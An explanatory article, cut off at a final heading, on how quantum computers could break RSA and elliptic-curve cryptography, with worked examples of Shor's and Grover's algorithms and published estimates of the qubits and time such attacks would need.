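# Quantum computing and its consequences for cryptography, security and strategic competition

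## What is a quantum computer, and what does encryption depend on?

A quantum computer stores and processes information in physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, that obey the rules of quantum mechanics. For most everyday computing it offers no benefit over an ordinary, or "classical", computer. But for a few mathematical problems it would need vastly fewer steps than any known classical method, and the cryptography that protects most internet traffic depends on two of those problems. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum method for solving both. Nobody has shown a machine that could run it against the keys people use. Today's quantum computers are still too small and make too many errors, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

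### Secret keys and public keys

Encryption uses a key, a long number, to turn readable data into what looks like random noise, and a key turns it back. In symmetric cryptography the same secret key does both. The most widely used symmetric cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), splits data into small blocks and uses the key to scramble each one in repeated rounds. A 256-bit key can take 2²⁵⁶ values, a number of 78 digits, and nobody has published an attack on the full cipher that does much better than guessing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a new attack on AES that researchers found with an AI model, but it works only against a version with fewer rounds and affects no system in use.

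Symmetric ciphers are fast, but both sides must already hold the same key. A browser contacting a shop's server for the first time shares no key with it, and if either sent one across the network, anyone listening could copy it. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, solves this problem. Each party generates a pair of related numbers, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The public number is easy to compute from the private one, but as far as anyone knows, no classical computer can do the reverse.

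Such key pairs have two uses. In key establishment, two parties use them to agree on a secret key over an open network, then use that key in a symmetric cipher to encrypt their data. An attacker who defeats key establishment can read other people's traffic. In a digital signature, the owner of a private key uses it to compute a value from a message, program or payment. Anyone with the public key can then check that the owner issued the item and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as a bank's website, issue malicious software as a genuine update, or spend someone else's cryptocurrency.

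### The two hard problems

The security of RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N together with a second number, e. The owner also chooses a private number, d, so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who can factor N into p and q can therefore quickly calculate d. To sign a message, the owner condenses it to a number h and computes s = hᵈ mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. A recipient computes sᵉ mod N and checks that the result is h.

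For example, the primes 3 and 11 give N = 33. We can use e = 3 and d = 7 because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The signature on the number 4 is then 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16, and 16³ mod 33 gives 4 again. Factoring 33 is easy, but in RSA-2048, a common size in practice, N has up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Although multiplying the primes is still trivial, factoring the result might take a classical computer billions of years.

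The other problem is the discrete logarithm, and the simplest scheme that uses it is Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Two parties openly agree on a prime p and a base g. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p; the other picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p, which was never sent over the network. With p = 23, g = 5 and the secrets 6 and 15, the two messages are 8 and 19, and both sides end up with 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 and has to find the discrete logarithm, which is the exponent that makes a power of 5 leave the remainder 8 when divided by 23. Trial and error works for numbers this small but is impractical for the sizes used in real systems.

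Elliptic-curve cryptography applies the same idea to points on a curve. A rule for "adding" two points gives a third, so adding a public point P to itself k times gives another point Q. The private key is k and the public key is Q. Repeated doubling gets from k to Q in a few hundred steps even when k has 77 digits, but there is no comparable shortcut from Q back to k. Classical attacks on curves are weaker than those on factoring, so a 256-bit curve key gives roughly the same protection as a 3,072-bit RSA key. This is why phones, browsers and most cryptocurrencies tend to use curves.

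No one has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts have failed, and that trust can erode without any quantum computer. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and described no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier NSA (2026), the US government's National Security Agency, had confirmed that the discoveries affect some systems now in use. These attacks are classical, but the companies and the NSA recommend the same remedy as for quantum attacks, which is to move to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June executive order, defines this as cryptography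 designed to resist both quantum and classical computers.

### One web connection, step by step

Secure web addresses use a protocol called Transport Layer Security, or TLS. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies the current version message by message. A single TLS connection uses everything described so far.

The browser first sends a message containing a fresh random number, a list of the symmetric ciphers it supports, and a "key share", the public half of a Diffie-Hellman key pair made for this connection alone. The server picks a cipher and replies with its own key share. Both sides then compute the same secret, derive symmetric keys from it, and use those keys to encrypt everything that follows.

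The browser now shares a key with somebody, but an impostor could have sent the reply. The server therefore sends its certificate, a file that ties the web address to a long-term public key. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key comes with the browser or operating system. The server also signs the whole exchange so far with the private key that matches the certificate. The browser checks both signatures. The authority's signature shows that the public key belongs to the site, and the server's signature shows that the holder of the matching private key sent this key share. Each side then sends a short check value, computed from all the messages using the shared secret, which would expose any tampering. The browser and server only then exchange the page, the password and the card number, encrypted with a symmetric cipher, often AES.

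Public-key cryptography is thus used only in the first fraction of a second and encrypts none of the data. Yet an eavesdropper who had recorded the connection and could compute discrete logarithms could recover the secret behind the browser's key share, derive the symmetric keys and decrypt everything without attacking AES. TLS 1.3 uses fresh key shares for each connection, so a thief who later steals the server's long-term key cannot decrypt old recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, doesn't protect against someone who can compute discrete logarithms, because the recording contains the key shares.

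Signatures are different in this respect, because nobody can impersonate a website in a conversation that ended years ago. A forger needs a key that people still trust. For the US government's most sensitive civilian systems, the White House set a deadline of the end of 2030 for key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a number called an amplitude for each of those values. The Quantum Insider's *Scott Aaronson, Demystifying Quantum Computing* (2024) summarises a talk in which Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on the theory of quantum computing, describes quantum mechanics as a change to the rules of probability. A probability lies between 0 and 1, but an amplitude can also be negative or, in general, a complex number, and squaring its size gives a probability. A qubit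 with non-zero amplitudes for both values is in superposition. Measuring it gives 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities set by the amplitudes, and destroys the superposition.

A qubit behaves differently from a tossed coin because its amplitudes can be negative. Applying a standard operation, the Hadamard gate, to a qubit that is certainly 0 gives it amplitudes of about 0.71 for 0 and 0.71 for 1. Squaring these gives a probability of one half for each outcome, so measuring the qubit now would be like tossing a fair coin. Applying the gate again instead of measuring makes the qubit certainly 0 again, whereas a second coin toss would be as random as the first. This happens because the gate turns a 1 into amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and *minus* 0.71 for 1. The two routes to the outcome 0 therefore contribute 0.5 each and add up to 1, while the two routes to the outcome 1 contribute 0.5 and −0.5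 and cancel. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference, and every quantum algorithm depends on it.

The number of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Three hundred qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. This growth is behind the popular claim that a quantum computer tries all answers at once, which Aaronson, writing in Quanta Magazine, calls the "fundamental misstep" of popular writing on the subject. Google's *The quantum era is coming. Are we ready to secure it?* makes a version of the claim when it describes the machines as able to "consider different options at the same time".

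One could put 256 qubits into an equal superposition of every possible 256-bit AES key, but measuring them would yield one key at random, with a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being the right one, which is no better than guessing. To do better, the designer of an algorithm has to arrange the steps so that the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to right answers reinforce one another, without knowing which answers are right. Very large gains seem to require a problem with some regularity that the algorithm can exploit. Factoring and discrete logarithms have a hidden repeating pattern of this kind. Aaronson writes that almost all experts doubt that quantum computers could quickly solve puzzles like finding the travelling salesperson's shortest route.

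AES has no known regularity of that kind, and a quantum search would not speed up guessing a 256-bit key enough to matter. The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) therefore keeps AES with 256-bit keys for every level of classified information. It rules out longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a defense against quantum computers.

### Why error correction is needed

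All of this assumes reliable qubits, but real ones often make errors. A physical qubit is one hardware unit, a single atom or a small circuit, and stray heat, electromagnetic noise and slightly mistimed control pulses all disturb its amplitudes. If an error occurs on average once in every thousand operations, a computation of a thousand operations has about a 37% chance of finishing without one, and a computation of ten thousand has less than one chance in twenty thousand. Breaking a real key takes far more operations than that.

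Engineers protect classical bits from errors by keeping copies and taking a majority vote. This does not work for qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to check it would destroy its superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads the information of one qubit over many physical qubits, storing it in the relations between them rather than in any single one. The whole group counts as one logical qubit. Additional qubits are used to check, in effect, whether neighbours agree, without measuring the encoded value. A classical computer uses the pattern of disagreements to infer where an error has probably occurred and work out the correction, and the cycle repeats until the computation ends.

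In the best-known scheme, the surface code, the physical qubits form a rectangular grid in which each interacts only with its nearest neighbours. According to Physics World, each logical qubit typically requires a few hundred to a few thousand physical ones. The extra qubits help only if the hardware is already fairly good, because the qubits that do the checking also make errors. Above a threshold physical error rate, a larger grid introduces more errors than it removes. Below it, each enlargement of the grid cuts the logical error rate steeply, and the machine can in principle compute for as long as one likes.

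### Quantum advantage, fault tolerance and code-breaking

News reports often conflate quantum advantage, fault tolerance and the ability to break real encryption keys, which are very different achievements. Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer has done a defined task, not necessarily a useful one, that no classical computer can do in comparable time or at comparable cost. In early demonstrations, machines without error correction drew samples from the output of randomly chosen circuits. Such claims can be overturned when someone finds a better classical method. A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects errors well enough to run very long computations reliably. It could do valuable chemistry and still have too few logical qubits to threaten any real key.

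A cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC, is one that can break today's public-key cryptography in a practical amount of time. The NSA uses the term to distinguish these machines from quantum computers that lack the performance to attack real systems. The definition includes time because a machine's size alone doesn't determine whether it could break a key soon enough to matter. Physics World describes one compact design, from the start-up Oratomic, that would need 120 years to break a single RSA-2048 key.

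As of December 2026, no government, company or laboratory has publicly shown that it has a CRQC. Laboratories and companies do operate small quantum computers, so Recht (2026) is wrong to write in *Cryptopocalypse* that "quantum computers don't exist", though the claim is fair if it is limited to code-breaking machines. Recht also points out that RSA is still in use 32 years after Shor's result. The White House order and the NSA announcement of 2 December both describe adversaries as still waiting for the ability to decrypt recorded traffic. This wording doesn't rule out a secret machine, because a government that had one would have good reason to keep describing that ability as a future one.

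## How would a quantum computer break encryption, and what can it not break?

Shor's algorithm factors a number N without searching for its factors. The quantum computer finds how often a certain sequence of numbers repeats, and an ordinary computer uses the answer to calculate the factors. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, the full version of the 1994 result, applies the same idea to discrete logarithms, which also breaks Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. The best general quantum attack on AES and similar ciphers is a search method with a much smaller speedup.

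### From factoring to a repeating sequence

If a number a is smaller than N and shares no factor with it, dividing 1, a, a², a³ and so on by N gives remainders that eventually return to 1 and then repeat. The period r is the smallest positive number for which aʳ mod N = 1. For N = 21 and a = 2, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and then 1 again, so the period is 6.

If the period r is even, it can usually be used to find the factors of N. Let b be the remainder when a^(r/2) is divided by N. Since b² leaves a remainder of 1, N divides b² − 1, which equals (b − 1)(b + 1). N cannot divide b − 1, because then the sequence would have returned to 1 earlier. If N does not divide b + 1 either, each bracket shares a factor with N, and the greatest common divisor of N and either bracket is a factor of N other than 1 and N. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for very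 large numbers. In the example, b = 2³ = 8, so the brackets are 7 and 9. Their greatest common divisors with 21 are 7 and 3, which are the prime factors of 21.

The method fails for some values of a. The number 4 has period 3, which is odd, and 5 has period 6, but 5³ leaves a remainder of 20, so b + 1 is 21 itself. Shor shows that when N is the product of two different odd primes, a random choice of a works at least half the time. For 21, six of the twelve eligible numbers work.

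Mathematicians knew this reduction in the 1970s, and it needs no quantum computer. But the period for a 2,048-bit N can have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows an efficient classical way to find it.

### The quantum steps for N = 21

Lavor, Manssur and Portugal (2008) work through the quantum part of this example in *Shor's Algorithm for Factoring Large Integers*. The machine has two registers, groups of qubits that each hold a number. The first must cover a range of between N² and 2N² exponents. Here N is 21 and N² is 441, so nine qubits, which give 512 values, are enough. The second register holds remainders below 21 and needs five qubits.

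A Hadamard gate on each of the nine qubits puts the first register into an equal superposition of all exponents x from 0 to 511. The machine then computes 2ˣ mod 21 into the second register by repeated squaring. A classical computer works out the remainders of 2¹, 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on in advance, starting with 2, 4, 16 and 4, and each exponent qubit controls whether the machine multiplies by the corresponding remainder. For example, the exponent 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, so the machine multiplies 4 × 16 × 2 to get 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. The circuit also has to erase its intermediate results, because leftovers that differ between exponents would prevent interference later. These multiplications make up most of the computation in a real attack.

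Suppose someone now measures the second register and reads 2. (The algorithm works without this measurement, but including it makes the rest easier to follow.) Only the exponents that lead to 2 remain in the first register, which are 1, 7, 13 and so on up to 511. These 86 numbers are spaced six apart, and that spacing is the period, but measuring the first register now would return just one of them at random. Another run would probably give a different remainder and starting point, so comparing readings from several runs would not help.

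The quantum Fourier transform removes the starting point's effect on the reading. Each of the 86 exponents contributes to every possible reading c from 0 to 511. Picture the contributions to a reading as arrows of equal length, each turned by 6c/512 of a full circle relative to the one before. When 6c/512 is close to a whole number, the arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up. For other readings, they point all around the circle and cancel. For c = 85, each turn is 510/512 of a circle, and the probability of reading 85 is about 11%. For c = 100, it is about 0.003%. A different starting point would rotate all the arrows together, which leaves these probabilities unchanged. The transform also needs few gates. On nine qubits, Shor's circuit uses 36 two-qubit gates and nine single-qubit ones.

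Each likely reading c lies near a multiple of 512/6, so c/512 is close to d/6 for some whole number d. The attacker knows only c, and recovers d and the 6 using continued fractions, a classical technique for finding the simplest fractions close to a given one. For a reading of 85, 85/512 = 1/(6 + 2/85), and dropping the small remainder gives 1/6. The next approximation is 42/253, whose denominator is too big because the period must be less than 21. The candidate is therefore 6, and 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21, as required.

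| Reading near | Simplest fraction | Candidate period | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | run again |
| 85 | 1/6 | 6 | correct |
| 171 | 1/3 | 3 | 2³ leaves 8; twice the candidate works |
| 256 | 1/2 | 2 | 2² leaves 4; three times the candidate works |
| 341 | 2/3 | 3 | 2³ leaves 8; twice the candidate works |
| 427 | 5/6 | 6 | correct |

Each row has roughly a one in six chance of occurring. Lavor and colleagues rerun the quantum part when the fraction has been reduced to lower terms, and find the period within two rounds about 55% of the time. Shor suggests testing small multiples of the candidate on a classical computer instead, which here raises the chance of finding the period in a single run to about five in six.

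The full example uses 14 qubits. In *Demonstration of Shor's factoring algorithm for N=21 on IBM quantum processors*, Skosana and Tame (2021) factored 21 on real hardware with five qubits, using a circuit simplified for that number. Such simplifications do not work for numbers whose factors are unknown.

### How the cost grows

The best classical factoring method, the number field sieve, takes roughly exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps to factor a number N. By this formula, doubling the length of N from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work by about a billion. With ordinary long multiplication, Shor's algorithm takes on the order of n³ steps for an n-bit number, because it performs about 2n multiplications of about n² steps each. This growth is polynomial, and doubling the length multiplies the work by only eight.

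Optimised designs scale similarly. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) counts the Toffoli gates an attack would need. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Researchers use the count as a measure of the whole computation because these gates require so many resources under error correction. Gidney's design needs 1.1 billion of them for a 1,024-bit number, 6.5 billion for 2,048 bits and 40 billion for 4,096 bits. Longer RSA keys would thus slow legitimate users down and give them little protection against such an attack.

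Gidney uses a variant that Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad published in 2017 instead of Shor's original period finding. It relies on the two primes p and q in an RSA key having about the same length. The attacker picks a number g and computes h = g^(N−1) mod N. Since g^((p−1)(q−1)) mod N is 1, h also equals g^(p+q−2) mod N. The discrete logarithm of h is therefore p + q − 2, which has only about half as many digits as N. With N = 35 and g = 2, h is 9. The discrete logarithm of 9 is 10, so the primes add up to 12. Since they multiply to 35, they are 5 and 7.

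Because the unknown is shorter, Gidney's design for RSA-2048 needs only 1,280 exponent qubits, compared with 4,096 in Shor's. In exchange, the attacker needs about nine runs and combines the results on a classical computer. Gidney's design also computes only the leading part of each remainder, which takes 33 qubits, and it needs 1,399 logical qubits in total. Researchers long assumed that the total could not be lower than the number of bits in N, which is 2,048.

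### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

Finding a discrete logarithm also means finding a hidden repetition, but in two dimensions. In the Diffie-Hellman example above, with p = 23 and g = 5, one party had the secret exponent 6 and sent 8, which is 5⁶ mod 23. For any exponents x and y, the value of 5ˣ × 8ʸ mod 23 therefore stays the same when y rises by 1 and x falls by 6, so finding this repetition reveals the secret exponent.

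The quantum computer puts both exponents into superposition, computes the result and applies a Fourier transform to each exponent register. In the ideal case, it then reads two numbers, u and v, that satisfy v = 6u modulo 22, where 22 is the period of the powers of 5. If u is 3 and v is 18, the attacker divides 18 by 3 modulo 22 and gets 6. The division works only if u shares no factor with 22; otherwise the attacker runs the machine again.

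In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is Q = kP, where P is a known point on the curve and k is the private key. The quantum computer computes xP + yQ, which equals (x + ky)P, and then measures two numbers, u and v, that satisfy v = ku modulo n, the number of points that P generates. On the curves in common use, n is prime, so any nonzero u, together with v, reveals k.

Adding two points on an elliptic curve is harder than a modular multiplication because it includes a division. Elliptic-curve encryption is still easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA because its keys are shorter. Short keys were enough against classical computers, whose attacks on elliptic curves are weaker than their attacks on RSA. But the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on key length, and a 256-bit curve key is an eighth as long as an RSA-2048 key.

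*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two designs for breaking the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The team, mostly from Google, withheld the circuits but published a cryptographic proof that it has a circuit of the stated size and that this circuit correctly adds curve points on 9,000 random test inputs.

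The number of logical qubits is close to Gidney's estimate for RSA-2048, but the gate count is 70 to 90 times lower. A shorter computation can tolerate a higher error rate per step, so each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits. The estimated machine therefore has under half a million physical qubits, compared with a million in Gidney's estimate. A longer curve would not restore much safety. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would need almost 5,000 logical qubits and take about 64 times as long.

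### What the machine-checked proof covers

*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) formalises both attacks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote definitions and proofs, and the human authors reviewed what the statements meant. One main theorem concerns factoring an RSA-2048 key with probability at least two thirds, using 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates. The other concerns P-256, a standard 256-bit elliptic curve, and gives the same probability with 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates.

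The proof assistant Lean has checked much of the mathematics described above. The proofs show that at least half of the choices for the number *a* work, that a close enough reading yields the true period, and that a valid pair *u* and *v* determines the private key. They also show that the circuits for modular addition and multiplication give the right results and clear their workspace.

Most of the headline figures, however, are inputs. The qubit and gate counts come from papers published in 2017 and 2021, so they differ from the more recent counts above. For RSA, the two-thirds probability follows from assuming that each of three independent attempts fails at most half the time. That assumption is about Shor's original method, but the gate count is for the Ekerå-Håstad variant. For P-256, the two-thirds probability is a premise of the theorem.

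The theorems also start from models that already contain the secret. The RSA theorem is only that some number equals one of two stored primes, which would be true even if quantum computers were impossible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and list a complete attack that starts from the public key alone as future work. Their proofs are therefore weak evidence about the resources needed to break a real key.

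The correctness of Shor's algorithm does not depend on them. In 2023 Peng and colleagues used another proof system, Coq, to certify a factoring program from its multiplication circuit to its probability of success, with bounds on the number of gates.

### Grover's search and AES

Shor's method needs a repeating pattern, and nobody has published an efficient way to use it against AES or the lattice problems behind much of the replacement cryptography. A quantum computer could still use the search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 against them. Grover's algorithm works on any problem where a computer can recognise the right answer, but it gives a much smaller speedup than Shor's method.

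With four possible keys, each key starts with an amplitude of 0.5. The machine tests all of them in superposition and flips the correct key's amplitude to −0.5. The average amplitude is now 0.25. A second operation reflects every amplitude about that average, so the three wrong keys go from 0.5 to 0 and the right one goes from −0.5 to 1. Measuring now gives the right key with certainty. With more keys, one round is not enough. When there are K keys, the correct one starts with an amplitude of 1/√K and gains about 2/√K in each early round, so the search takes about 0.79 × √K rounds. Trying keys one at a time takes K/2 attempts on average.

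AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and Grover's search needs about 2⁶⁴ rounds to find the right one. These rounds have to run one after another, so at one microsecond each they would take about 585,000 years. Ordinary computers can make 2⁶⁴ guesses because thousands of chips share the work. Many people believe that a quantum computer halves the security of a key, leaving AES-128 as weak as a 64-bit cipher, but Valsorda calls this a misconception in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*.

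Dividing K keys among M machines makes the search only √M times faster, because each machine still needs √(K/M) rounds to search its share. A million machines would need 585 years, and a trillion would need seven months. Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no quantum method can do better if it uses the cipher only to test keys.

A microsecond per round is also very generous to the attacker, because every round has to run the whole cipher. *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2* (Karagiannis, 2026) uses Lean to calculate the consequences of Zalka's result, which it assumes rather than proves. Its example uses a published AES circuit in which each round has 15,040 successive layers of resource-intensive gates. In its strictest scenario, the US standards agency NIST allows 2⁴⁰ successive operations, a number that *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks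 evaluation* (2026) equates with roughly a year of computing. Within that limit, an attacker using this circuit would need at least 3.9 × 10²² machines.

Shallower circuits lower this number considerably, because it is proportional to the square of the depth. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank* cites a newer AES circuit with 30 such layers. Running the cipher and then reversing it would take 60 layers per round, which reduces the requirement to about 6 × 10¹⁷ machines, still an absurd number. Researchers have also used AI to find better parallel search methods, but Karagiannis calculates that these bring no gain against a single AES key.

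Valsorda concludes that no symmetric key needs to get longer. APNIC's *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026) quotes his description of this view as a near-consensus among experts and standards bodies. The NSA nevertheless requires 256-bit keys for classified information. The extra length is best understood as a safety margin, because Zalka's limit applies only to attacks that treat the cipher as a black box, and someone could still find a weakness in the design of AES that makes an attack faster. Without such a weakness, a Grover search for an AES-256 key would take about 10²⁵ years at a microsecond per round.

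### Hash functions and Bitcoin mining

A hash function condenses any file or message into a short, fixed-length value, and finding an input that produces a given value should be infeasible. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit value, so Grover's search would need about 2¹²⁸ rounds to find such an input. Karagiannis uses an earlier estimate that the whole search would take 2¹⁵³·⁸ error-correction cycles. At a microsecond per cycle, that is more than 10³² years.

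Bitcoin mining uses the same function. Miners look for a number that makes the hash of a new block of transactions fall below a threshold, which is an easier search because many inputs qualify. Babbush and colleagues consider a quantum computer that could evaluate SHA-256 in a microsecond, an assumption they call "fantastical". By their calculation it would match 0.25 trillion ordinary hashes per second, while one widely used mining machine performs 110 trillion. Under realistic assumptions the quantum miner would be more than ten billion times slower still. A better way to get bitcoins with a quantum computer would be to run Shor's algorithm on other people's public keys and forge the signatures that transfer their coins.

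## How large a machine would the attack need?

On the type of machine whose error correction researchers understand best, breaking RSA-2048 would take just under a million physical qubits and several days. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take about half as many qubits and roughly twenty minutes. Other published designs need only 100,000 or 12,000 qubits, but they either take months to run or rely on qubits or connections that nobody has demonstrated at scale. All these figures are calculated from the numbers of logical qubits and Toffoli gates given above.

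### From logical qubits to physical ones

An estimate of the machine's size starts with the error rate the computation can tolerate. In Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048, each run uses up to 1,600 logical qubits, including workspace, for about 12 hours. The machine checks each logical qubit for errors once per microsecond, in a round of checks called a cycle. This creates about 7 × 10¹³ chances for a logical error, and a single error can spoil the run. Gidney therefore aims for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit per cycle, which gives each run a 93% chance of finishing without a logical error.

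The surface code reaches such a target by using a larger grid for each logical qubit. The distance, d, is the number of data qubits along each side of the grid. The greater the distance, the more errors have to line up before the correction goes wrong. If p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold, the logical error rate falls roughly as

(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

and each logical qubit takes up about 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, including the ones that do the checking.

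Suppose that one operation in 1,000 fails, the threshold is one in 100 and the distance is 25. Then p/p_th is 1/10, the exponent is 13 and the logical error rate is about 10⁻¹³. Each logical qubit needs 2 × 26² = 1,352 physical qubits, so 1,400 logical qubits need about 1.9 million. The rule is crude because it leaves out a constant factor. In Gidney's more detailed projections, the logical error rate at the same distance is 10⁻¹⁵. Reaching that rate under the simple rule would take a distance of 29 and about 2.5 million physical qubits.

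The running time depends mostly on the Toffoli gates. The surface code cannot apply these gates directly, so each one uses up a "magic state", a set of qubits prepared separately, to a very high standard, in areas of the machine called factories. Gidney's design has six factories, which together deliver one magic state every 25 microseconds. Adding two 33-qubit numbers takes 32 magic states, or 0.8 milliseconds, and clearing the workspace afterwards takes up to another 0.8 milliseconds. A full run takes 12 hours. The attack needs about nine runs, and some will fail, so the total comes to five days, which Gidney rounds up to a week.

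### Cheaper storage for idle qubits

Gidney's machine needs fewer than 1.9 million qubits because most of its logical qubits are idle most of the time. The exponent alone takes up 1,280 of them. Mundada, Khindanov and colleagues calculate in *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (2026) that the average qubit in this algorithm is idle 96–97% of the time.

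Gidney stores idle logical qubits in surface-code patches arranged in rows and columns, and the machine occasionally checks each row and column as a whole. These checks catch errors that get past the correction within a patch, so the patches can be smaller. This arrangement, called the "yoked" surface code, needs 430 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,352. The 1,280 stored qubits take up 550,400 physical qubits, the 131 active ones 177,112, and the factories and their workspace 170,352. The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million to leave some slack.

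In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. That estimate is unusually easy to compare with the 2025 one because both assume the same hardware: a flat grid in which each qubit connects to its four nearest neighbours, one error per 1,000 operations, a one-microsecond cycle, and a ten-microsecond "reaction time" for the control computer to read a measurement and choose the next operation. Much of the twentyfold reduction in qubits came from accepting a longer computation. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time in days fell by only a third, from 6.7 million to about 4.5 million.

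Mundada and colleagues, at the company Q-CTRL, take the separation of storage from computing further. They divide Gidney's program among processor, memory and factory modules and schedule every operation, including the transfers between modules. Their machine has 381,000 qubits and takes 9.2 days. An extra unit just for additions shortens this to 4.9 days and raises the number of qubits to 439,000. (The 138-fold saving in their title is for a different computation, the quantum Fourier transform.)

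### Codes with long-range connections

A surface-code patch holds only one logical qubit because each check can involve only neighbouring qubits. The surface code belongs to a family called quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which use only a few qubits per check. In other codes of this family, those qubits can be far apart, so one block can store many logical qubits. One such code uses 510 data qubits and 510 checking qubits to hold 16 logical qubits at distance 24. That is about 64 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 1,151 for a surface code of the same distance.

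The start-up Iceberg Quantum used such codes in a design it published in February 2026. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimate that fewer than 100,000 qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in a month, with the same error rate, cycle time and reaction time as Gidney's machine. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, calculate that the design would take 15 days with 110,000 qubits and less than two days with 250,000.

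Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, doubt that this is the easier machine to build. Their main argument is that chips with complicated connections might have higher error rates, so half a million simply connected qubits could be easier to make than 100,000 complicated ones. They write that Pinnacle requires each qubit to connect to ten others, with wires that cross. An earlier LDPC design, the "bicycle" architecture, needs seven connections per qubit, some of them long-range, which nobody had shown in a superconducting device. They also point to Pinnacle's month-long runtime and to its codes' lack of extensive simulations and efficient decoders, the classical programs that locate errors and have to keep up with the machine.

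Iceberg Quantum addressed part of this in September. The original design moves its measuring circuits to different positions relative to the stored data, so a qubit needs different connections at different times. Superconducting chips can't do this, because their wiring is fixed when they are made. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster, Peham and Cohen, 2026) describes a version that leaves the measuring circuits in place and shifts the data past them. This version needs about 120,000 qubits and still takes a month, and simulations support its error rates. But each qubit still needs eight connections, twice as many as in the grid, so Google's argument about manufacturing stands until someone makes such a chip with low enough error rates.

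### Neutral atoms

Long-range connections are easier with neutral atoms, because laser beams can hold the atoms and move them next to one another. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), Cain, Xu and colleagues from Caltech, Berkeley and the start-up Oratomic use these connections to pack logical qubits very densely. Their largest code stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms, not counting the atoms used to check for errors.

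A machine with only 11,961 atoms would be slow, taking 264 days to break the P-256 curve. The attack runs 90 million Toffoli gates one after another. Each gate takes about 250 cycles, or a quarter of a second if a cycle lasts one millisecond, as Cain and colleagues assume. RSA-2048 needs billions of gates, so the same kind of machine would take more than 25 years to factor one number. The smallest version would take the 120 years already mentioned, which Mundada and colleagues call unfeasible.

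Running many gates at once would make the attack much faster. Cain and colleagues project that breaking P-256 would take 10 days with 26,000 atoms, and that breaking RSA-2048 would take 97 days with 102,000. These projections are much less certain than the slow ones. The machine would have to apply 130 Toffoli gates at once for P-256 and 1,160 for RSA-2048, but simulations of the underlying technique have covered about ten simultaneous measurements. The projections also use codes that the team had not yet published.

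Even the slow version depends on assumptions that experiments have not yet met. A recent experiment needed several milliseconds per cycle. The logical error rates at the relevant noise levels are too low to simulate, so the team extrapolated them from noisier cases. To succeed 90% of the time, the 11,961-atom machine would need a physical error rate of about 0.07%, somewhat lower than the usual 0.1%.

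### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

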